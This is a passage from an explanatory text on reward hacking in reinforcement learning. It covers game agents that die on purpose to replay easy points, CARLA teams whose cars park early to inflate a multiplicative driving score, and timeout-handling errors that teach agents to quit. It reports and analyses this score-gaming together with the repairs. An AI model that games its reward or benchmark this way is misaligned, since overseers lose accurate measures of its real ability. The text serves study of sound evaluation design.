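If it presses on, it earns 100 + 0.2 × 2,900 = 680 points. If it keeps replaying the first stretch, it completes 20 cycles of 150 steps each and earns 2,000 points.

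The break-even rate follows from a single restart. Let the stretch give $S$ points in $L$ steps, let the restart take $C$ steps, and let $r$ be the number of points per step from pressing on. A restart uses $L + C$ steps and earns $S$. Pressing on for the same number of steps earns $r(L + C)$. The restart therefore earns more as long as

$$r < \frac{S}{L+C} = \frac{100}{150} \approx 0.667$$

Setting the two totals equal, 100 + 2,900$r$ = 2,000, gives a slightly lower break-even rate of 0.655, because the agent that earns 2,000 spends its last 50 steps on a restart that earns nothing. If it presses on during those steps instead, it earns 2,000 + 50$r$, and the break-even rate is 0.667.

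The formula doesn't include the total number of steps, so as long as a full cycle still fits, a longer step budget changes only how much the agent gains from the exploit. With $r = 0.2$, each restart gains the agent 100 − 30 = 70 points, and the 19 restarts that fit into 3,000 steps gain it 1,330 points.

An agent with these scores can get stuck replaying. It earns 0.2 points per step on the second level, and would have to more than triple that rate before moving on scored more than replaying. If it doubled the rate to 0.4, pressing on would earn 1,260 points in total, still far less than replaying. Like the delivery robot that always crashes, an agent that always replays gets no practice at the harder task. Saunders and colleagues call the *Road Runner* exploit a *local optimum*, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score even though a very different policy would raise it.

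Discounting makes the exploit less attractive because the agent must restart before it can earn the points again. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the 100 points are spread evenly over the stretch. When the agent dies, the replay is worth about 38 points. Continuing for the same 150 steps is worth about 78$r$, so the agent gains by restarting only when $r$ is below 0.49.

Limiting the agent's lives also reduces the gain from dying. With three lives, the agent can die twice and keep playing. It would play the first stretch three times in a total of 400 steps, then continue for the remaining 2,600, earning 300 + 520 = 820 points. That is 140 more than it gets without dying, compared with 1,330 more when lives are unlimited.

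### Which agents count the reward after a death

The calculation assumes that points from the replay count towards the agent's return. For a standard episodic agent, they don't count if death ends the episode, even though the next episode begins with 100 easy points. By the stopping rule, such an agent should therefore keep playing, even at 0.2 points per step, rather than die to start a new episode.

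*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with two kinds of reward, the game's points and a bonus for seeing something new. The return from the bonus continues past a game over. The paper argues that an agent whose return is zero after a game over might avoid risky moves too much, when losing only means replaying the opening. The return from the game's points does stop at game over, because otherwise an agent could find a reward near the start, deliberately lose, and repeat this forever. The paper gives this possibility as a reason for the design, not as something observed in its experiments.

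Restarting can raise an agent's score when an episode includes several lives, as it did in *Road Runner*. The bird's death there ends only one attempt within the episode, so all the points the agent scores afterwards still count.

Researchers disagree about whether losing a life should end the episode. According to *Observe and Look Further* (2018), most people who train agents on Atari games treat a lost life as the end of the episode during training, which makes agents cautious because a fatal action then has a value of 0. Hester and colleagues did not, and neither did *Observe and Look Further*, whose human expert could keep playing after losing a life. Saunders and colleagues list the life-as-ending setting for *Space Invaders* but not for *Road Runner*. Both *Road Runner* experiments therefore seem to have used the setting in which the exploit can raise the score.

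*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) defends treating a lost life as the end of an episode, arguing that it is hard to imagine a game in which the best policy would be to lose a life. *Road Runner* is close to a counterexample, at least for an agent that hasn't mastered Level 2. *Dopamine* (2018), a research framework for game-playing agents, turns this setting off by default, partly because an agent trained with it cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compared agents with and without information about lost lives on three games and concluded that their scores are not comparable.

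Restarting can also raise an agent's score when the score is the total reward over a fixed number of steps. The *Sonic* benchmark avoids this by averaging the reward over episodes. An agent that learns from one episode at a time would not learn to exploit a fixed-step total, but a method that tries many policies and keeps those with the highest totals would favour any policy that did.

Finally, the software may reset the game without telling the learning algorithm that the episode has ended. The algorithm then treats the start of the new game as the state that follows dying. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes such an agent as being moved back to the starting state rather than failing, so it can recover from any mistake.

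Whether this makes dying attractive depends on what the agent finds at the start. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents without an end-of-episode signal and rewarded them only for events they could not predict. These agents learned to avoid dying because it took them back to the opening, which was the least rewarding part of the game for them since they had seen it many times and could predict it well. In *Breakout*, running out of lives replaces a complicated pattern of broken bricks with the familiar full wall. For a points-seeking *Road Runner* agent, however, the opening is the most rewarding part of the game that it can play well.

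### Other games in which agents spend lives or repeat rewards

In a similar exploit in the game *Q\*bert*, the agent wins back the life it loses. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents with an evolution strategy, a method that makes random changes to a policy, plays a whole episode with each variant and combines the highest-scoring ones. They let each episode run over several lives, up to 25,000 steps, so that agents could learn strategies that span more than one life.

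One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life. The agent then repeated the cycle. Because the extra life replaced the lost one, the number of lives didn't limit the exploit as it would in the three-life example.

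Some deaths in that study came from bad play rather than from exploiting the score. In *Seaquest*, the agents dived to the bottom of the sea, shot left and right, and soon died because they did not react to their falling oxygen supply. They would have scored more by surfacing.

*First return, then explore* (2020) describes agents that gave up lives to save time. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of connected rooms full of traps, an agent that loses a life restarts at the room's entrance. An agent trained with one version of the paper's method, Go-Explore, learned to die to get past hazards or return to an entrance faster, since losing a life didn't lower its score. It often reached the treasure room at the end of the level on its last life, when a bug in the Atari software prevents an agent from moving to the next level. The researchers dealt with this by ending that version's training episodes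 at the first death.

Reports from 2026 describe agents that repeat a reward without dying. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug in *Montezuma's Revenge* that lets an agent carrying a key jump off a rope in one room, lose the key and receive a reward. The key later reappears in the first room, so the agent can fetch it and repeat this for as long as the game lasts. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game *StarCraft II* that earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Instead of destroying the enemies, the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again. In these games the reward becomes available again if the agent waits, whereas in *Road Runner* the bird has to die to bring it back.

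An agent gains nothing from replaying easy parts if the score doesn't accumulate. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) tests agents on puzzle-like games where they can restart a level at any time. Each restart uses one action from a cap of 3$L$ + 10, where $L$ is the length of the shortest known solution, and the score is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the level. If the shortest solution takes 20 actions, the cap is 70. An agent that gets stuck after 30 actions and restarts has 39 left, enough to solve the level, but it earns nothing extra for replaying the easy parts.

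### Does the time limit cause the exploit?

Neither Saunders and colleagues nor Hester and colleagues tested whether a time limit causes the *Road Runner* exploit. They didn't train agents under different time limits and compare how often the agents died on purpose.

In principle, the exploit can work without a cap. In the discounted calculation above, which has no cap, the agent still gains by restarting when it earns less than 0.49 points per step on the harder level. Discounting has a similar effect to a deadline because it makes earlier points worth more.

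The exploit can raise the score even without discounting, if lives are limited. Suppose the agent has three lives and unlimited time, and resumes on Level 2 if it dies there. It earns 100 points on the first stretch and an average of $m$ points per life on Level 2. If it uses all three lives on Level 2, it earns 100 + 3$m$. If it uses two of them to replay the first stretch, it earns 300 + $m$. Replaying is better when $m$ is less than 100, however long the replays take. A beginner who dies soon after reaching Level 2 may well score more by using a life on Level 1.

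## How did a driving benchmark come to reward stopping after about a kilometre?

Research groups competing on a benchmark for self-driving software found that a car could score higher by ending its route early. The car did not restart afterwards, unlike the *Road Runner* agent, which gained by dying because it could collect the same points again. On routes about 10 km long, the groups programmed their cars to park after one or two kilometres, and in one group's tests this multiplied the score by more than five. This worked because the benchmark multiplied the credit for distance by a penalty for infractions, so an infraction late in the route reduced the credit for all the distance before it.

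The benchmark is the CARLA Leaderboard, which scores each team's software from 0 to 100 on driving a simulated car along secret routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the first version, the routes were 1 to 2 km long and had six kinds of traffic hazard. *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, a master's thesis (Zimmerlin, 2024), reports that the best scores on that version rose from under 10 in 2020 to nearly 80 in 2023. Scores fell back to single digits on version 2.0, which has routes of about 10 km and 38 kinds of hazard, including construction sites that force the car into the oncoming lane.

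### A score that multiplies

Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a route's score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes half its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 50 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21. The overall score is the average over all routes.

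The proof that stopping early never raises the total when no reward is negative assumes that rewards are simply added. Here the car never loses points for covering distance, but hitting a vehicle takes away 40% of the points it has earned so far, which is 4 points if it has 10 and 20 if it has 50. Each kilometre of a 10 km route adds at most 10 points. The car therefore risks more and more for the same gain, until stopping becomes the better choice.

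Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out where that point lies. Let $L$ be the length of the route in kilometres, $x$ the fraction of it that the car completes, and $I$ the factor by which the car's infractions multiply the penalty in an average kilometre. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre and commits no other infraction has $I = 0.6$. If infractions build up evenly with distance, the penalty after $xL$ kilometres is $I^{xL}$, and the score is roughly

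$$DS(x) \approx 100\,x\,I^{xL}$$

The slope of this curve is $100\,I^{xL}(1 + xL\ln I)$. Because $\ln I$ is negative, the slope starts out positive and reaches zero at

$$x_{\max} = -\frac{1}{L \ln I}$$

Multiplying by $L$ gives the best stopping distance in kilometres, $-1/\ln I$, which doesn't depend on the length of the route. Driving from kilometre 1 to kilometre 2 doubles the distance covered, while driving from 9 to 10 adds only 11%, but each kilometre multiplies the penalty factor by the same $I$. The score is highest if the car stops when the percentage gain in distance no longer makes up for the percentage loss from the penalty.

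Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated $I = 0.43$ for their own car. With $L = 10.295$, the average length of the official test routes, the formula gives $x_{\max} = 0.115$, or 1.18 km. The curve is fairly flat around that point and then falls steeply:

| Distance driven (km) | 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 10.295 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score by the formula | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.02 |

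Finishing the route is best only if $I$ is above 0.907. Over a route of this length, the car must therefore keep more than about 37% (1/*e*) of its score after all its infractions. Hitting two vehicles in 10 km leaves it with 36%, which is slightly too little.

### How the teams stopped their cars

Zimmerlin and colleagues at the University of Tübingen entered the neural network TransFuser++ (TF++) in the 2024 CARLA challenge. The network came first on the track that allows a detailed map and second on the sensors-only track. The team measured its infraction rate on 20 public validation routes in the simulated town Town13. Early results suggested that the secret test routes had fewer hazards per kilometre, so the team set the stopping distance to 1.5 km instead of 1.18 km.

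When the car's speed sensor indicates that it has covered that distance, the software sets its target speed to zero. CARLA ends a route without penalty when an agent takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, so the car keeps the score it had when it parked. The incentive to park early comes from the product in the score.

The team also ran the car on the Town13 routes with and without the stopping rule, and averaged three evaluations of each.

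| Version of TF++ | Stopping rule | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data include Town13 | No | 68.53% | 0.96 |
| Training data include Town13 | Yes | 11.47% | 5.10 |
| Training data exclude Town13 | No | 50.20% | 1.08 |
| Training data exclude Town13 | Yes | 10.91% | 3.73 |

In a similar test in Zimmerlin's thesis, early stopping raised the score from 0.70 to 4.81 but cut route completion from 70.1% to 8.0%. The network steered and braked the same way in both conditions, so the higher score did not come from better driving.

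Cars that kept driving scored far above the 0.02 that the formula predicts for a full route, because they did not complete every route and because the formula ignores random variation in the number of infractions. It calculates the score from the average number of infractions, which gives a lower result than averaging the scores themselves. For example, a car with an even chance of hitting no vehicles or two keeps (1 + 0.36)/2 = 68% of its score on average, while a car that always hits one keeps 60%. If all of the TF++ car's infractions were collisions with vehicles, and these happened at random, the best stopping distance would be about 1.5 km rather than 1.18 km.

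The car that beat TF++ on the sensor track also stopped on purpose. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, write that they track the distance travelled and stop after a set distance, once the steering angle is close to zero. They wait for a straight stretch because other vehicles might hit a car parked in the middle of an intersection. They tried four distances on the official test server:

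| Stopping distance (m) | 1,300 | 1,800 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 3.93 | 4.49 | 6.87 | 6.35 |

Renz and colleagues conclude that the stopping distance strongly affects the final score. Moving it from 1,800 to 2,100 m added 2.38 points, more than the 1.28 points they gained by redesigning how the network plans its path. But these gains come from comparing single submissions, and scores vary a lot between identical runs. Three further submissions with the 2,100 m rule scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3, and three with the 2,400 m rule scored 6.3, 6.3 and 4.8, so the averages were nearly the same (5.87 and 5.8).

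The formula would also have given this team a different stopping distance. Using the car's infractions per kilometre on the test routes, as listed in Zimmerlin's thesis, $I$ is about 0.48 and the best stopping distance is about 1.4 km. Either hazards are spread unevenly along the secret routes, which the formula doesn't account for, or the low score at 1,300 m was partly bad luck.

In both cars, the team wrote the stopping rule into the software to raise its leaderboard score. The driving networks could not have learned the rule, because they were trained to imitate a rule-based expert program and never received the score as a reward. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same score would have the same incentive to stop, but neither team trained one.

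### Did every good entry stop early?

Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all good submissions to Leaderboard 2.0 used early termination, "either explicitly or implicitly", because none of them completed more than 18.1% of the route. This is certain for TF++ and CarLLaVA, since both teams describe their rules for stopping early. For the other entries, low completion is weak evidence, because poor entries also completed little of the route. CARLA's own baseline agent completed 15.20% of the route and scored 0.25, according to Renz and colleagues. An older version of TF++ with no training on the new hazards completed 8.53% and scored 0.58.

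The thesis contains a better test, since it lists how often each car stood still until the simulator ended the route.

| Entry | Driving score | Route completed | Blocked events per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarLLaVA | 6.9 | 18.1% | 0.453 |
| TF++ (two versions) | 5.2 and 5.6 | 11.3% and 11.8% | 0.727 and 0.693 |
| Kyber-E2E | 3.5 | 8.5% | 0.000 |
| LRM | 1.2 | 9.6% | 0.598 |

CarLLaVA has one blocked event every 2.2 km, and TF++ has one every 1.4 km. Both rates fit the distances at which the teams parked their cars. Kyber-E2E, a system from Huawei, has no blocked events, so it did not end its routes by standing still for three minutes. CARLA also ends a route if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or if the agent's code produces an error. A team could trigger either of these on purpose, but a badly working system would trigger them by accident.

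*Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2024) describes Kyber-E2E in detail and mentions no stopping rule. It notes that perception errors can stop the car, for instance when it mistakes a green light for a red one in bad weather and waits indefinitely. On the validation routes, the submitted system completed 39.01% of the distance and scored 1.99, while a variant with one processing step removed completed only 8.59% and scored 2.45. A car could therefore benefit from the flaw in the score by getting stuck early, even without a rule telling it to stop.

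If "implicit" stopping includes breaking down, the inference is true of every entry, but then it doesn't show what the teams intended. The evidence for deliberate stopping covers the two best entries, whose teams had ties to each other. Renz worked both at Tübingen and at the driving company Wayve, and Zimmerlin and colleagues thank her for a "useful exchange".

### The organisers change the penalty

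The organisers explain on CARLA's news page that participants had learned over time that it was best to end the simulation after a certain percentage of the route, because driving further risked higher penalties than staying still. They object that such strategies "go against the spirit of the leaderboard", since the aim becomes finding the best moment to stop instead of improving the driving software.

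They responded by changing the score. Since March 2025, version 2.1 has used the same routes and hazards with a new penalty, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is a weight for that type. The route score is still the percentage completed times the penalty.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Weight in 2.1 | Penalty in 2.1 after one |
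|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Under the new formula, a single infraction lowers the score by nearly the same amount as before, but repeated infractions lower it much less. After hitting ten vehicles, a car keeps 12.5% of its score, compared with 0.6% under the old formula. Scores have therefore risen overall, and the organisers advise against comparing results across the two versions of the benchmark.

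If a car collects infractions at a constant rate, the new score always rises with distance. Let $w$ be the total weight of infractions per kilometre and $d$ the distance driven. Then

$$DS(d) = \frac{100}{L}\cdot\frac{d}{1+wd}, \qquad DS'(d) = \frac{100}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{(1+wd)^2} > 0$$

The slope is positive at every distance, but it shrinks quickly. With $w = 1$ and a 10 km route, the car has 6.0 points after 1.5 km, 8.3 after 5 km and 9.1 at the end, so the second half of the route adds less than one point.

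### Does stopping early still pay?

The organisers write that, with the new penalty, early stopping "will no longer be valid". The constant-rate result supports this claim only for a car whose infractions arrive evenly. Suppose instead that a car reaches the halfway point without an infraction and expects infractions with a total weight of 2 on the remaining half, perhaps because of dense traffic ahead. It scores 50 if it parks, and 100/3, or about 33, if it finishes and collects exactly that weight. If the weight comes from hitting vehicles at random, about 2.9 of them on average, the number of collisions varies between runs and the average score from finishing rises to about 40, which is still lower than the score from parking.

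In general, a car that has completed a fraction $x$ of the route with infractions of total weight $W$ scores higher by stopping if it is sure to add more than $(1+W)(1-x)/x$ in infraction weight on the rest of the route. For a car halfway along with no infractions, the threshold is 1, and two collisions with vehicles would exceed it.

The other rules of version 2.1 don't prevent this. A car that takes no action for 180 simulated seconds still has its route ended, and the list of penalties still includes none for this. CARLA does apply a penalty of up to 0.4 for driving too slowly compared with nearby traffic, but only each time the car completes a quarter of the route, so a car that parks just after the halfway mark never reaches the next check. If CARLA applied the full 0.4, the parked car would score 50/1.4, or about 36, and the advantage would largely disappear. A hazard that traps the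 car carries a penalty of 0.4 after four minutes, but a car that parks as it reaches one has its route ended after three. The remaining danger is that someone drives into the parked car, which would cut its score to 29.

A car can gain by counting its own infractions and stopping after a lucky start, even if it can't foresee a difficult stretch. For example, a hypothetical car might hit one vehicle per kilometre on average, at random, on a 10 km route. That is slightly better than TF++, which hit about 1.2 per kilometre on the official test routes. About one run in twenty would still be clean after 3 km. The car would then score 30 by stopping and about 19 on average by finishing, even though its infraction rate never changes.

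Stopping in those runs and finishing all others raises the car's average score from 13.6 to about 14.2. More detailed rules that also stop the car after one or two collisions would gain somewhat more. Under version 2.0, the same car would have raised its average from 1.8 to 8.2 by always parking after 1.5 km, without keeping any count. The new formula has therefore removed most of the incentive to stop early.

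### The normalised driving score

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different repair. Their *normalised driving score* keeps the multiplication but counts infractions per kilometre driven instead of infractions in total. The penalty is then $I$ itself rather than $I^{xL}$, and the score is

$$\widehat{DS}(x) \approx 100\,x\,I$$

This measure rises linearly with distance, so a car with a constant infraction rate does best by finishing. Because the new penalty is much milder, the team multiplied every factor by 0.2 to keep scores in the old range, which lowered the factor for hitting a vehicle from 0.6 to 0.12. In the thesis, the car that drove on scored 5.02 on this measure and the car that stopped early scored 0.98, whereas the official score ranked the car that stopped early higher.

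The table compares all these formulas using the constructed car. The last column gives the average score from finishing in the lucky runs that are still clean after 3 km. Stopping at that point scores 30 under every formula.

| Formula | Always stop at 1.5 km | Always finish | Finish after a clean 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 2.0 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Leaderboard 2.1 | 8.7 | 13.6 | 19 |
| Normalised, original factors | 9.7 | 60.8 | 71 |
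| Normalised, factors × 0.2 | 4.8 | 14.8 | 26 |

Only the normalised score with its original factors makes finishing the better choice in both situations. Multiplying the factors by 0.2 brings back a small reward for stopping after a lucky start, because each collision then lowers the score so much more. Even with the original factors, a car could gain by stopping before a stretch that was dangerous enough. Dividing by distance also means that every further clean kilometre reduces the penalty for earlier infractions. This encourages a car to continue after an early crash, but it also gives two cars with the same number of collisions different penalties if one drives farther.

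### How researchers report results now

Some researchers avoid the problem by testing on short routes. *Bench2Drive*, a set of 220 routes of about 150 metres, multiplies infraction penalties in nearly the same way as Leaderboard 2.0, but a car with an $I$ of 0.43 would finish long before the 1.18 km at which stopping gives a better score than driving on. *SimLingo* (2025), which presents a successor to CarLLaVA with language abilities, reports its main driving results on Bench2Drive, partly because the official leaderboard had closed temporarily in June 2024. CarLLaVA scores 85.94 on these routes and 6.87 on the leaderboard, and much of the difference comes from route length, since a car on a short route has little time to accumulate infractions.

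Short routes make it harder to see whether a car can keep driving safely for long. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) therefore reports the ordinary driving score on Bench2Drive and on a set of routes of about 1.5 km, but the normalised score on the long Town13 routes. On the Town13 routes, its planner, which receives the exact positions of other road users instead of sensor data, scores 28.6. TF++ scores 4.94, and the rule-based expert that both systems learned from scores 61.55.

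Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, use the version 2.1 formula without a stopping rule. They also drive the Town13 routes because, they say, the official test server is inactive. In their runs, TF++ completes 39.3% of the distance and scores 4.44, and adding a module that predicts collisions raises the score to 5.07. They argue that the new formula strongly encourages cars to complete the route, but the encouragement is weak for a car with this many collisions because its score barely rises after the first few kilometres.

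A score for TF++ on the long routes now means little without the formula and the stopping rule beside it. These are the published figures for versions that had not seen Town13 in training:

| Formula | Stopping rule | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 2.0 | No | 1.08 | Zimmerlin and colleagues |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | Yes | 3.73 | Zimmerlin and colleagues |
| Normalised, factors × 0.2 | No | 2.12 | Gerstenecker and colleagues |
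| Leaderboard 2.1 | No | 4.44 | Koran and colleagues |

Someone who compared the first and last rows without knowing the formula had changed would conclude that the car had become four times better.

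## Can the way a time limit is handled in training teach an agent to quit?

The cars in the driving benchmark stopped early because the score rewarded stopping. An agent can also learn to end episodes early when the objective favours continuing, if the learning algorithm handles the time limit wrongly. Many programs have treated a timeout as though the task had ended. This makes them underestimate the value of continuing, so the agent may end an episode for less reward than it would get by carrying on. Algorithms that learn rewards from demonstrations can make a related mistake by assigning a value of zero to the end of an episode, even though the scale of the learned rewards has no natural zero.

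### How bootstrapping works

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate each state's *value*, the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. Many of them bootstrap, because waiting until an episode ends to add up the rewards is slow, and the totals vary a lot from one episode to the next. After each step, these algorithms add the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state, and move the estimate for the previous state towards that sum, called the *target*.

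Suppose the estimates are 10 for state A and 12 for state B. The agent moves from A to B and receives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for A is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88. An algorithm that moves a tenth of the way toward the target at each update raises its estimate for A from 10 to about 10.3. Over many updates, later rewards come to affect the estimates for earlier states.

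After a real ending no rewards follow, so the next state has a value of zero and the target is just the last reward. If the robot had crashed on reaching B, the target for A would correctly be 1, and the estimate would fall to 9.1. But if the episode stopped only because training time ran out, the robot could have gone on from B and collected about 12 more. The target should still be 12.88, and an algorithm that uses 1 leaves out the later rewards.

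### What happens when a timeout counts as an ending

In a constructed example, an agent receives 1 at every step of a task that never ends and looks the same at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, going on for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The designer cuts training episodes off after 100 steps, and the agent cannot see the clock. One update in every hundred therefore comes from a timeout. If the algorithm treats timeouts as endings, the target is 1 for that update and 1 + 0.99$V$ for the other 99, where $V$ is the current estimate. The estimate settles where it equals the average target:

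$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{99}{100}\,V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{1}{1-0.9801} \approx 50$$

If the environment also has an exit that ends the episode with a reward of 60, the reward function still favours staying, which is worth 100. An agent with correct estimates would therefore stay. But this agent estimates the value of staying at about 50, so it leaves.

| Cap (steps) | Learned value of staying | True value | Exit that pays 60 |
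|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 100 | Agent takes it |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | Agent takes it |
| 300 | 75 | 100 | Agent refuses it |
| 1,000 | 91 | 100 | Agent refuses it |

Here a shorter cap makes quitting more likely, whereas a longer cap made crashing more attractive for the delivery robot with a step penalty.

The error pulls estimates towards zero, so it doesn't always favour quitting. If every step gave a reward of −1 instead, staying would be worth −100 and the agent would learn about −50. It would then stay rather than take an exit with a reward of −60, although leaving is better. If all rewards are positive but the exit gives none, the agent stays, because even an estimate that is far too low is above zero. A mislabelled timeout makes an agent quit only when combined with something else, such as a reward for exiting.

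Early penalties can also have this effect. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step for the 20 steps it takes to climb a ramp, then earns 1 per step for as long as it stays at the top. Climbing is worth about 64 at a discount factor of 0.99. If training episodes last 25 steps, the robot spends only five steps at the top in each episode, the last of which ends in a timeout. When the algorithm counts that timeout as an ending, its estimate of the value of being at the top settles at about 5 instead of 100. Climbing then appears to be worth about −14, so a robot that can leave the task with zero reward does so at the bottom of the ramp.

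Training can also become unstable, because the agent's behaviour determines how often it reaches the time limit. In the example with the 60-point exit, an agent that leaves at once never reaches the limit. If it then tries waiting one step before leaving, it earns 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4, slightly more than 60, so it learns to wait longer. Eventually it runs into timeouts again, and its estimate of the value of staying drops. Pardo and colleagues point out this dependence on the agent's policy and name unstable training as one of the consequences.

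### Two rules for two kinds of limit

Pardo and colleagues give the standard treatment of the problem, with one update rule for limits that are part of the task and another for limits that exist only in training. They credit a 1997 paper by Harada with first showing that an agent in a time-limited task needs to know how much time is left.

When the limit belongs to the task, the target $y$ after a move to state $s'$ with reward $r$ is

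$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending, including a timeout} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat{v}(s', T-t-1)$ is the estimated value of the next state with $T-t-1$ steps left. A timeout counts as a real ending, which is right because nothing after the deadline matters. The agent must also see the remaining time. Otherwise it cannot distinguish a state with 200 steps left from the same state with one step left, and the algorithm averages two very different targets into one estimate.

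When the limit exists only in training, the rule is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at endings that belong to the task} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout}\end{cases}$$

Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*. In the example with the 60-point exit, the update at the timeout now uses the same target as every other update, 1 + 0.99$V$, so the estimate settles at 100 and the agent does not take the exit.

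Either rule causes problems when used for the wrong task. The deadline rule made Hopper dive at step 300, which is a defect in a robot that has to keep hopping. Partial-episode bootstrapping in a task with a real deadline would make the agent plan for time it will never have.

An agent that treats timeouts as endings but can't observe the remaining time handles neither kind of task properly. In the two-state task with the trap, which Pardo and colleagues call the "Last Moment problem", it can't tell when it has reached the final step. Its best policy is to never jump, which gives a return of 0, whereas a time-aware agent can get 1.

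The small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 shows how the estimates go wrong. Pardo and colleagues trained a table of values with *Q-learning*, a simple bootstrapping algorithm. They derived what the table converges to when the agent can't see the three-step limit. Squares next to the goals get their correct values, 49 and 19. On any other square, a third of the updates come from the last step and leave out the future, so the value is

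$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(-1 + 0.99\max_{s'} v(s')\big) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1)$$

with the maximum taken over neighbouring squares. This gives about 31 for a square two moves from the larger goal, 20 for three moves and 12 for four. No agent can make four moves in three steps, so an agent that starts there and heads for that goal only loses 3 points. With a real deadline, these estimates are too high.

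If the limit exists only in training, the same estimates are too low, and the agent ends its episodes too soon. On the square two moves from the smaller goal and five from the larger, the formula gives a value of about 12 for heading to the smaller goal and about 7 for heading to the larger. The agent therefore walks to the smaller goal and ends the episode with a total of 18, when it could have had 45. Pardo and colleagues report that this agent always went for the closest goal. This is the same mistake as in the constructed example, observed in a real agent, with the smaller goal as the rewarded exit. Partial-episode bootstrapping removed the mistake.

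On simulated robots, the error mostly weakened learning. Pardo and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train agents with and without a clock on 19 control tasks, nearly all capped at 1,000 steps. Agents without a clock often kept up at first and then levelled off. Pardo and colleagues explain that better agents survive longer and so reach the time limit more often, which makes the conflicting updates more frequent. With a discount factor of 1, training often collapsed for agents without a clock. One Hopper agent trained this way learned to stand still and collect the small reward for staying upright.

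For tasks without a natural end, researchers trained Hopper and the two-legged Walker in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million. Agents with partial-episode bootstrapping clearly beat ordinary PPO agents, even ones trained with a cap of 1,000 steps. In another run, Hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million, about two hours of simulated time. An agent can therefore learn to keep going without ever experiencing a long episode, provided the algorithm doesn't count the cut-off as an ending.

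Timeouts cause particular trouble for algorithms that use *experience replay*, which means storing past steps and learning from them again later. The stored timeouts reflect how an older policy behaved, so they become misleading as the policy changes. In a grid with a 200-step cap and a penalty of 1 per step, Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that learning got much worse as the store grew. When they changed only how timeouts were handled, learning was faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

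Partial-episode bootstrapping depends on a good estimate of the value of the state in which the episode was cut off. If every episode is short and starts in the same place, the agent may never see what happens after the limit, which would make the estimate a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from widely varied states.

### Why Gymnasium reports two signals

An algorithm can follow the right rule only if the environment reports why an episode ended. Until version 0.26, the OpenAI Gym library returned a single signal called "done", which meant only that the environment needed a reset. A separate information field recorded whether the time limit was the cause. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, an explanation of the change from the organisation that maintains Gymnasium, cites Pardo and colleagues and reports that many programmers didn't know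 about this field. They used "done" for everything:

$$\text{wrong: } y = r + \gamma(1-\text{done})\,\hat{v}(s') \qquad \text{right: } y = r + \gamma(1-\text{terminated})\,\hat{v}(s')$$

In July 2022, the developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a well-known algorithm for learning to play games) and found that only one of these tutorials, from Google's TensorFlow Agents library, handled timeouts correctly. That library's environments return a discount factor instead of "done", so the algorithm directly receives the weight to give the next state.

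From version 0.26, Gym and its successor Gymnasium return "terminated" and "truncated" separately. The developers had considered a version of "done" that also recorded why the episode ended, but rejected it because old programs would have kept running without errors and ignored the new information. Returning two signals broke those programs, which forced their owners to fix them. The developers rejected Google's approach partly for the same reason, and partly because Gym is supposed to describe environments without assuming anything about the algorithm.

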